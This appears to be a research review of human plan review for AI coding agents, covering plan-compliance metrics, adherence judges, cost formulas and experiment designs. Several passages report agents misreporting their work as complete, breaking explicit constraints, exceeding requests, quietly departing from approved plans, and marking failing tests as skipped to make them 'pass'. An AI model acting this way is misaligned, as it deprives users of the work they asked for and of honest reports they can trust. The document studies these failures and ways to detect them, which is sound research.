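The overall score is the cube root of the product of phase compliance, order compliance and fidelity, so a low score on any one of them lowers the overall score. In one of Liu and colleagues' examples, the agent began reproducing the bug at step 1, navigating at step 5, patching at step 8 and validating at step 10. All four phases occurred and nothing else did, so phase compliance and fidelity are both 1. Only three of the phases first occurred in the right order, so order compliance is 3/4 and the overall score is about 0.91. An agent that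 navigates, patches and stops scores 2/4 on phase compliance, 2/4 on order compliance and 1 on fidelity, so its overall score is about 0.63.

These are the results under the standard plan. Each pair gives the average for runs that fixed the bug, then for runs that didn't.

| Model | Phase compliance | Order compliance | Phase fidelity | Overall | Bugs fixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | 0.72 / 0.76 | 0.72 / 0.76 | 0.82 / 0.82 | 0.75 / 0.77 | 56.3% |
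| DeepSeek-V3 | 0.79 / 0.77 | 0.74 / 0.73 | 0.99 / 0.99 | 0.83 / 0.81 | 38.4% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.73 / 0.68 | 0.69 / 0.63 | 0.86 / 0.87 | 0.76 / 0.72 | 39.4% |
| Devstral-small | 0.99 / 0.95 | 0.99 / 0.95 | 0.80 / 0.81 | 0.92 / 0.90 | 64.8% |

Devstral-small almost always went through the four phases in order, but it also often ran the project's existing tests, which the plan didn't mention. GPT-5 mini often skipped reproduction. DeepSeek-V3 added almost no extra steps, but it left phases out or changed their order. On 31 bugs from SWE-bench Pro, a harder benchmark, compliance was 13% lower on average.

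For three of the models, successful runs followed the plan slightly more closely than failed ones, but the difference was statistically significant only for Devstral-small and DeepSeek-R1. GPT-5 mini's successful runs followed the plan less closely than its failed ones, probably because it skipped reproducing easy bugs and fixed them anyway. On the hardest bugs, though, its overall compliance was 0.83 when it succeeded and 0.68 when it failed.

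Experiments that changed the plan give better evidence of causation than these correlations. All four models fixed fewer bugs without a plan, and the drop was largest for DeepSeek-R1, which followed the plan least. A plan can therefore help an agent that follows it only loosely. Repeating the plan every five steps raised the success rate of all four models, although compliance improved only for DeepSeek-V3.

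These scores can't be used as the last factor in the catch rate, because the study doesn't measure how closely agents follow a person's edits. Every task came with the same general phases, and no reviewer changed them. The scores also don't reflect what happens within a phase. An agent that reads the shop's files, writes a failing test, writes the query and runs the test would score 1 even if the query counted cancelled orders.

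The setting closest to an edit moved the patch phase before the reproduction phase. Devstral-small's successful runs scored 0.99 for covering the phases but 0.75 for order, the same score an agent gets for keeping the usual order. An agent might likewise override a reviewer's edit that conflicts with a habit from its training. A specific instruction such as "leave out cancelled orders" may be easier to follow, but the study didn't include one.

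### Plans the model writes for the task

In commercial plan modes, the model writes a plan for the task. Oota, Herrera and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLM Agents Execute the Plans They Declare?*, tested this without a human reviewer. The model wrote a plan, received it as part of its input, and then worked one action at a time. A rule-based checker counted the plan as followed only if the model carried out every step the checker could score, in the stated order. Extra actions were allowed.

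On SWE-bench Verified, DeepSeek-V4-Flash followed its plan in 25.4% of runs, Qwen3.6-35B in 23.5% and Gemma-4-26B in 12.1%. The models followed longer plans less often, with rates of 13% to 26% for plans with four or five steps and 4% to 16% for those with six or seven. Some decline is unavoidable under such a strict test. An agent with a 95% chance of carrying out each step correctly, independently of the others, would complete a five-step plan 77% of the time and a ten-step plan 60%.

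The checker is also unreliable. On 100 runs of simulated household tasks, its agreement with two human annotators was 0.31 and 0.34, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The annotators agreed with each other hardly any better (0.35), so even people find it hard to judge whether an agent followed a plan.

Oota and colleagues then built software that runs the plan itself and hands the model one part at a time. These are the shares of SWE-bench bugs that each method fixed:

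| Method | DeepSeek-V4-Flash | Qwen3.6-35B | Gemma-4-26B |
|---|---|---|---|
| No plan | 38.4% | 17.9% | 12.7% |
| Plan in the model's input only | 36.0% | 22.3% | 12.6% |
| Software runs a fixed plan | 37.2% | 30.3% | 24.7% |
| Software runs the plan, and the model may revise the remaining steps | 39.5% | 23.9% | 17.0% |
| Software assigns subtasks to separate workers | 44.2% | 33.0% | 29.0% |

Enforcing a fixed plan helped the two weaker models considerably and DeepSeek hardly at all. Letting the models revise the plan worked slightly better for DeepSeek and worse for the others. The workers did best, but that method also changes how the model divides the task, so compliance alone doesn't explain the result. Software that controls the sequence can stop an agent from skipping or reordering steps, though the model may still misread a step.

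### A model as the judge of compliance

Rules for matching steps to actions are hard to write for every kind of task, so some researchers use a language model as the judge. *What is Your Agent's GPA?* (Jia, Huang and colleagues, 2025) proposes a framework, Goal-Plan-Action, that separates plan quality from plan adherence. An agent can follow a bad plan or abandon a good one, and a single score would not show which had happened. The adherence judge, which used Claude Sonnet 4, compares the record of a run with each planned step.

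Jia and colleagues tested this judge on records from a research agent that searched the web and read documents. On 59 test records, its score matched a human's 86.4% of the time on a three-level scale, and the two sets of scores had a correlation of 0.917 on the original four-point scale. It caught 89.2% of the known adherence errors, but only 52.3% of its flags matched a known error. The share of its flags that were real errors is probably higher, because the researchers found the list of known errors incomplete.

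Of the 281 errors in these records, 65 concerned adherence and only 14 concerned plan quality. If coding agents fail in the same proportions, most of their errors start after plan review ends. The study doesn't show whether they do, because the coding agent in its data didn't write out a plan, so the researchers couldn't apply the adherence judge to it.

If the agent changes its plan partway through, the framework's adherence judge compares later actions with the new version. An agent could therefore replace the plan a person had approved and still get the top adherence score. A tool for plan review would have to keep the approved version and judge the work against it.

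### Departures in real coding sessions

In *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users*, Tang, Chen and colleagues (2026) analysed logs of 20,574 real sessions from 1,639 software projects, recorded between September 2024 and April 2026. They used GPT-5.4 to find episodes in which a developer visibly objected to or corrected what the agent had done. The model found 16,118 such episodes, and human annotators judged 93% of a sample to be genuine.

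The agent broke an explicit constraint in 38.3% of the episodes, misreported its own work in 22.6% and went beyond the request in 10.2%. An episode could fall into more than one group. In one case, a developer asked for a database change to allow empty values in a single column, and the agent expanded it into a full migration. In another, the developer asked why a slide was in landscape format, and the agent changed the format of the whole presentation.

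False reports are especially a problem for reviewers who check the plan instead of the work. One developer asked an agent to confirm that a task was complete and working. The agent replied that all ten parts were in place, but the developer then hit an error because the database lacked a column that the new feature needed. Comparing the plan with the agent's report would not have revealed the problem, because the two matched.

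These percentages are shares of the failures that developers objected to, so they don't show how often agents depart from instructions. The instructions didn't necessarily come from an approved plan, either. The shop's report could use UTC for months without appearing in such a study, because the manager would have no reason to complain. Episodes per user message fell over the period, but broken constraints and false reports made up a growing share of them.

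*Babysitting AI Agents* (Mittal, Neville and colleagues, 2026) examined complaints about agents in Reddit posts. Of the 6,623 failures reported, 763 (11.5%) were departures from an agreed or expected course of work. The researchers paraphrase one user's complaint as "I approve the plan, then it quietly does something else." People post about what annoys them, so the percentage doesn't measure how often agents do this. In a follow-up survey of 73 experienced users, the kinds of failure participants rated most serious tended to be those they expected to be hardest to notice.

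### When departing from the plan is right

Some departures from the plan improve the result. In the bug-fixing study, there were 31 bugs that a model fixed consistently only when it had no plan. Liu and colleagues inspected such cases and found that the standard plan had led the model to write a faulty reproduction test, which caused repeated failed patches. With no plan, the model skipped the test and fixed the bug, though it may have seen the solution in training. An incomplete plan could also be worse than no plan. GPT-5 mini fixed far fewer bugs when the plan left out validation, because it stopped finding and correcting its bad patches. Liu and colleagues conclude that developers should use compliance as a warning signal and not train agents to maximise it.

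A departure from the plan matters to a reviewer if it changes something she decided. If the shop's agent looks up names before it groups the orders, the report can come out the same. If it finds that the database spells the status "canceled" and filters on that spelling, it departs from the plan's wording but does what the manager wanted. Subtracting a fixed five hours moves orders into the wrong month, even though it also looks like a sensible way around an obstacle.

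An agent that followed the plan exactly would also put every harmful edit into the code. If the manager had told the agent to divide by the number of customers, the best response would be to question the instruction before writing any code. If the agent silently ignored it, she would get the right figures this time, but she could no longer rely on the plan to know what the program does.

Poor compliance doesn't change the break-even share of flawed plans, however. If the code follows only a share c of edits, good and bad alike, and otherwise behaves as the original plan would have, the gain g and the damage d both shrink by the same factor, which cancels out:

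q = cd / (cg + cd) = d / (g + d)

### Checking the code against the plan

One way to check whether code follows the plan is to link each step to the lines that carry it out. Missing links can point to forgotten steps or to code the plan didn't call for. *Tracybot* (2026) describes a tool that links each line written by an agent to the plan and prompts behind it, and keeps earlier links when the line changes. The latest prompt alone often explains little, because it may just be "go ahead". *TraceDev* (2026) presents a system in which one agent maintains a graph of links between requirements, design and code while others write and test the program. The system outperformed two earlier ones on 125 descriptions of software features, but it also differs from them in other ways, so the links may not be the reason.

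Software can also recover links after the code is written. *Rethinking Requirement-to-Code Traceability Through Single-Agent and Multi-Agent Approaches* (2026) proposes three ways to do this: one model alone, one model whose links are then corrected in a further round, and several models that debate. All three give the names of the relevant files, which helps in a large project, but in the shop every step would probably link to the same file. Even a link to the exact line shows only where the agent dealt with a step. The step for converting to New York time would link to the line that subtracts five hours, and the reader would still have to know that this is wrong.

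Tests based on the plan check what the program does. The manager's three examples, with a cancelled order, a late-evening order and a guest, would catch several of the departures. A test with an order placed at 12:30 a.m. on 1 October would catch the fixed five hours. The tests need realistic data, because a test using an order marked "cancelled" would pass even if the real database used "canceled". The agent should also be unable to change the tests. One Reddit user in Mittal and colleagues' data asked an agent to make failing tests pass, and it marked them to be skipped.

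A second model can compare the approved plan with the changes to the code. It should receive the actual changes rather than the first agent's summary, which may be false. It could spot the deleted $1 orders, because nothing in the plan mentions them. It would probably accept a filter on "cancelled", which matches the plan word for word, unless it could also look at the data. Jia and colleagues' results suggest the model would raise many alarms for a person to sort through. A person who can't read code could make the same comparison using a rule-based translation of the program.

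The tool can also ask for approval again when the plan changes. Mittal and colleagues recommend that tools show users changes to the agreed terms as the work proceeds, instead of asking them to approve individual actions. The agent could report that the time zone function doesn't work and propose the fixed five hours before using them. To avoid a new stream of prompts, the tool would ask only about changes that affect the results or scope. This requires the agent to detect that something has changed. An agent that takes "last month" to mean the previous 30 days would detect no change, so the manager would get no prompt, and the error would remain until a test or a reader of the code exposed it.

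## How much of the gain over direct generation comes from the human

If a team gets better code after switching from direct generation to plan review, some or all of the gain may come from the model working out the steps first. A reviewer may also improve the code by correcting a mistake in the plan, or by reading the plan and supplying a fact that the request left out, such as whether the shop's report should include guest buyers.

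A user can sometimes supply a missing fact without a plan. If the manager had typed "include guests, leave out cancelled orders and use New York time" in her first message, direct generation might have given her the right report. A study that compares a planning tool with an ordinary chat combines all these effects in one number.

### Four arms that would separate the effects

To separate them, researchers would need to run the same model on the same requests under four conditions, or arms:

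- **Direct generation.** The model writes the code, and the researchers score its first program.
- **Unreviewed plan.** The model drafts a plan and codes from it, and nobody reads the plan.
- **Reviewed plan.** A person edits that same draft before the model codes from it.
- **Code review.** The model generates the code directly, and a person spends as long correcting it as the other reviewers spent on the plan.

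In an invented example, the success rate is 60% for direct generation, 64% for unreviewed plans, 72% for reviewed plans and 74% for code review. Researchers who compared only direct generation and reviewed plans would find a gain of 12 points and might credit it all to the reviewers. The result for unreviewed plans shows that 4 of those points come from the model's own planning and 8 from the person. Code review has the highest success rate, so the reviewers would have used their time better by reviewing the code.

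The comparison also has to account for compute. Drafting a plan and then coding from it uses more compute than direct generation, and a model may improve as much by making several direct attempts.

Even a four-arm experiment can't show how much of the gain comes from correcting mistakes and how much from supplying missing facts. To separate the two, researchers could run the experiment once with incomplete requests and once with requests that state every relevant fact. With complete requests, reviewers have no facts to add, so any gain over the unreviewed plan is the benefit of correcting mistakes minus the harm from bad edits. If the gain is larger with incomplete requests, the difference would come mainly from the facts reviewers supply.

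Such an experiment would need about 530 independent results in each arm to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference between 64% and 72% at the usual significance threshold. The studies of Phasewise and NaturalEdit had 36 per condition. Giving every arm the same tasks would reduce the number needed, though probably not to 36.

### Early evidence on planning without a person

Planning improved older models' results substantially even without human review. In *Self-planning Code Generation with Large Language Models*, Jiang, Dong and colleagues (2023) gave code-davinci-002 eight example requests with short numbered plans. The model then wrote its own plan for each HumanEval task and coded from it. It solved 60.3% of the tasks, compared with 48.1% by direct generation.

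Part of this gain came from the examples in the planning prompts, which the direct prompts lacked. With examples of requests and finished code but no plans, the model solved 52.6% of the tasks, so planning accounts for about 7.7 of the 12.2 points. On a version of the benchmark with many more tests per task, planning scored only 2 points higher than prompting with these examples.

The model solved 74.4% when it received plans that another prompt had generated from the correct reference code. This is a poor estimate of what a perfect reviewer could add, because those plans could contain details of the solution that a reviewer wouldn't know.

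In *Assessing Code Generation with Intermediate Languages*, Deng, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested eleven models on HumanEval tasks in five programming languages. For models with more than ten billion parameters, sketching the solution in prose first raised average success by 0.4 to 2.7 points, depending on the language.

Deng and colleagues also examined whether a correct intermediate result leads to correct final code, using programs in another language as the intermediate step, such as C++ before Rust. For GPT-3.5, success in the first language had a correlation of 0.11 to 0.50 with success in the second, where 1 is a perfect correlation. Separate direct attempts in the two languages had a similar correlation (0.31 to 0.43), since some tasks are easy in any language. They suggest that models may benefit from writing out intermediate steps even when those steps contain errors.

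If the same held for plans, correcting them would achieve little. But when the researchers supplied a correct intermediate program, the success rate rose by an average of 21.6% for the GPT models, though by only 3.5% for the largest CodeLlama model. So correctness mattered a good deal for some models, although a finished program contains much more information than a plan. The researchers didn't measure the correlation for plans in prose.

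Repeating the request can also improve results. GPT-4's success rate in Rust rose by 20.1% when the prompt included the model's first answer and repeated the task, without asking for corrections. A fair comparison therefore gives direct generation extra attempts.

### Newer models gain little from an unreviewed plan

Miller (2026), in *Review Beats Planning*, tested whether one model should help another before or after it codes. The coder was Qwen2.5-Coder-14B and the helper was Qwen3-32B, a larger general model. These are the results on HumanEval+, a version of HumanEval with more tests:

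| Method | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| Coder alone | 78.0% |
| Helper alone | 84.1% |
| Helper plans, coder writes the code | 75.6% |
| Coder writes the code, helper reviews it, coder fixes it | 87.8% |
| The same, with up to three retries after failed example tests | 90.2% |

Miller found 15 tasks that the coder solved alone but failed with a plan, and 14 where the plan helped. In seven of the 15 failures, the coder used a library that the plan suggested but did not import it. In another, the plan fixed the spelling of a deliberately misspelled variable name, so the program no longer matched the tests.

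The reviewer in this study is a model, so the result doesn't show that people should review code instead of plans. The study also tests a handover from a stronger model to a weaker one, whereas a coding agent often writes and carries out its own plan. The review method also included a list of allowed imports for the coder, which may explain part of the method's lead. An agent that runs its code would quickly detect a missing import.

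*Beyond Passing Tests* (Kadam, October 2026) compares planning with direct generation more fairly. Models made either four planned attempts or four direct ones, and software chose the best of the four using visible tests and warnings from code-checking tools. On programming contests held after the models' training ended, planning made no clear difference for any of four models, and it did not clearly beat a single direct attempt either.

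The study also ran thirteen models on DeepSWE, a set of 113 long tasks in real software projects. Planning scored higher than four direct attempts for four of the models and lower for nine. Many of these differences could be due to chance, but Claude Opus 5.5 solved 75.2% of the tasks with a single direct attempt and 68.2% with planning, a drop larger than the margin of error.

Asking newer models for a written plan may add little because they already plan during direct generation. Claude Opus 5.5 always reasons before it answers. In the bug-fixing study by Liu and colleagues, agents without a plan still went through some phases of the standard plan.

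Fan, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *An Empirical Study of Harness Design for Coding Agents*, switched planning on and off in the same coding agent. With planning on, the model wrote a plan at the start and updated it as it worked. These are the results on SWE-bench Verified:

| Model | Bugs fixed without planning | Bugs fixed with planning |
|---|---|---|
| Nemotron-3 30B | 13.6% | 25.2% |
| Nemotron-3 120B | 46.6% | 44.0% |
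| Nemotron-3 550B | 67.8% | 65.8% |
| Mistral-Medium-3.5-128B | 69.0% | 68.6% |

Only the change for the smallest model was statistically significant. That model stopped before editing any file in 68.6% of runs without planning and 27.8% with planning. The 120B model did so more often with planning (24.4%) than without (15.6%), and the 550B and Mistral models rarely did so either way.

*SlopCodeBench* (2026), in which agents repeatedly extend their own programs, also found no consistent benefit from prompting GPT-5.3 Codex, GPT-5.4 or GPT-5.5 to plan first. With models like these, most of the benefit of plan review probably has to come from what the person adds or corrects. However, Kadam's planning prompts differ from commercial plan modes, in which the agent explores the project before drafting the plan.

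### Which arms the human studies include

The table shows which arms each of the main studies with people included. "Benchmark only" means the researchers tested the arm without people, on a separate set of tasks. The column for reviewed plans also covers explanations and tests.

| Study | Direct generation | Unreviewed plan | Reviewed plan | Code review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kazemitabaar and colleagues (Phasewise, Stepwise) | No | In a pre-test | Yes | Yes, with read-only assumptions |
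| Zhang and colleagues (NeuroSync) | No | No | Yes | Partly, through further chat requests |
| Tang and colleagues (NaturalEdit) | Benchmark only | Benchmark only | Yes | Mostly, through direct instructions |
| Tian and colleagues (STEPS) | Benchmark only | No | Yes | No |
| Fakhoury and colleagues (TiCoder) | Benchmark only | No | Yes | Yes, by choosing among five programs |
| He and colleagues (*Plan-Then-Execute*) | No | Yes | Yes | No, but some people checked each action |
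| He and colleagues (AMBIPOM) | No | No | Yes | No |
| Takerngsaksiri and colleagues (HULA) | No | On other issues | Yes | Only after plan review |

No study in the table ran all four arms on the same tasks. Participants in an ordinary chat can look at the result and ask for changes, so the comparison group also benefits from human correction. This makes the plan's advantage look smaller than it would against direct generation without corrections.

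The study of Phasewise and Stepwise comes closest to measuring what people add, because people given occasional hints completed nearly all the tasks that the model alone had always failed. They did about as well with the chat baseline, so their contribution didn't depend on being able to edit a plan. People would contribute less on ordinary work, where the model fails less often.

*Plan-Then-Execute* is the only user study in the table that compared reviewed and unreviewed plans on the same tasks. Its tasks were everyday errands, and the participants had no special knowledge to add. In the NeuroSync study, participants knew things the model didn't, and the tool clearly beat the chat. This difference fits the idea that people help most by supplying information the model lacks, although the two studies differ in many other ways.

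Code review is also realistic only for people who can read code. The shop's manager might instead look at the finished report and ask why some customers are missing. A four-arm study would have to give her the report as well as the program, or the code-review arm would be unfairly weak.

### What review costs and what it saves

Plan review takes time even when the plan is sound, but it can prevent work on the wrong program. It saves time overall if

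w + r + e < q × k × R

Here w, r and e are the average minutes spent waiting, reading and editing per plan, q is the share of plans with an error, k is the share of those errors that the review removes, and R is the rework that each error would otherwise cause.

Suppose a review takes six minutes and each error would cause 40 minutes of rework. With the catch rate of 0.26 from the invented example at the start, review saves time only if more than 58% of plans are wrong (6 / (0.26 × 40)). If the rework takes four hours, the threshold falls to about 10%. This supports reviewing plans for large changes and skipping review for small ones. Harmful edits would raise both thresholds because they create additional rework.

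The formula counts only errors that someone eventually notices. If nobody discovers that the shop's report omits guest buyers, the error causes no rework, but the manager may make bad decisions because of it. The harm from those decisions can easily outweigh the few minutes saved by skipping the review.

Planning can also reduce the cost of running the model, even if no person reads the plan. In the experiment by Fan and colleagues, it cut the average cost of a SWE-bench task from $3.31 to $2.33 for Nemotron-3 550B and from $4.65 to $3.14 for the Mistral model, mainly because the agents spent less time rechecking their edits. It raised the cost for the smallest model from $0.02 to $0.09 because its runs lasted longer. *RigorBench* (2026) found that agents that had to plan and verify their work often used fewer tokens overall, because they wasted fewer on failed attempts to recover from mistakes.

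*Human-AI Synergy in Agentic Code Review* (2026) reports that human reviewers exchange 11.8% more rounds of comments on AI-generated code than on human-written code. Reviewing a plan first might prevent some of those exchanges but would not replace code review, so a team that does both should count the human effort spent on each.

### How stronger models change the balance

As models improve, they make fewer mistakes that a reviewer could correct, but they still have no access to preferences the user hasn't expressed anywhere. The reviewer's contribution should therefore shift from correcting the model's reasoning to supplying missing facts. None of the studies in the table tests this prediction by comparing reviews of plans from a weaker and a stronger model.

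The following figures are invented. Suppose a reviewer repairs 40% of flawed plans of either kind and damages 3% of sound ones:

| Per 100 plans | Weaker model | Stronger model |
|---|---|---|
| Contain a reasoning mistake | 30 | 3 |
| Lack a fact that only the user knows | 20 | 20 |
| Are sound | 50 | 77 |
| Reasoning mistakes the reviewer corrects | 12 | 1.2 |
| Missing facts the reviewer supplies | 8 | 8 |
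| Sound plans the reviewer damages | 1.5 | 2.3 |
| Net gain from review | 18.5 | 6.9 |

Harmful edits cancel 7.5% of the reviewer's repairs with the weaker model and 25% with the stronger one, in line with the break-even formula. With the stronger model, missing facts account for 8 of the 9.2 repairs, so questions about the user's wishes would be a better use of the reviewer's time than checking every step.

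Data from 2026 support parts of this argument. In the AMBIPOM research, stronger models wrote fewer faulty plans. Fan and colleagues found that planning helped only the weakest model fix more bugs, and Kadam found no consistent gain for current models. But these results concern the models' own planning and don't measure what a reviewer adds.

Miller's study offers indirect evidence about missing facts. Review by the larger model raised the coder's score by 9.8 points on HumanEval+, where the tasks come with detailed descriptions and examples, but by only 2.3 points on MBPP+, where most have a one-line description. Miller then had the larger model add its own examples and edge cases to the short descriptions before reviewing the code, but these additions didn't make the descriptions more informative, and the score stayed at 69.8%. Both models were small by current standards, though, and the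 two benchmarks differ in more than the length of their descriptions.

The table holds the number of missing facts constant, but it may change as agents get stronger. A stronger agent might open last year's sales reports, see that they include guest buyers, and do the same without asking. But users may also trust stronger agents with bigger, vaguer tasks, which leave more decisions open. The remaining reasoning mistakes could also be subtler, so reviewers might catch fewer than 40% of them.

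Researchers could test the prediction by running the four arms with an older and a newer model. The gap between reviewed and unreviewed plans should shrink or even turn negative for the newer model when requests are complete, but much of it should remain when they are incomplete.
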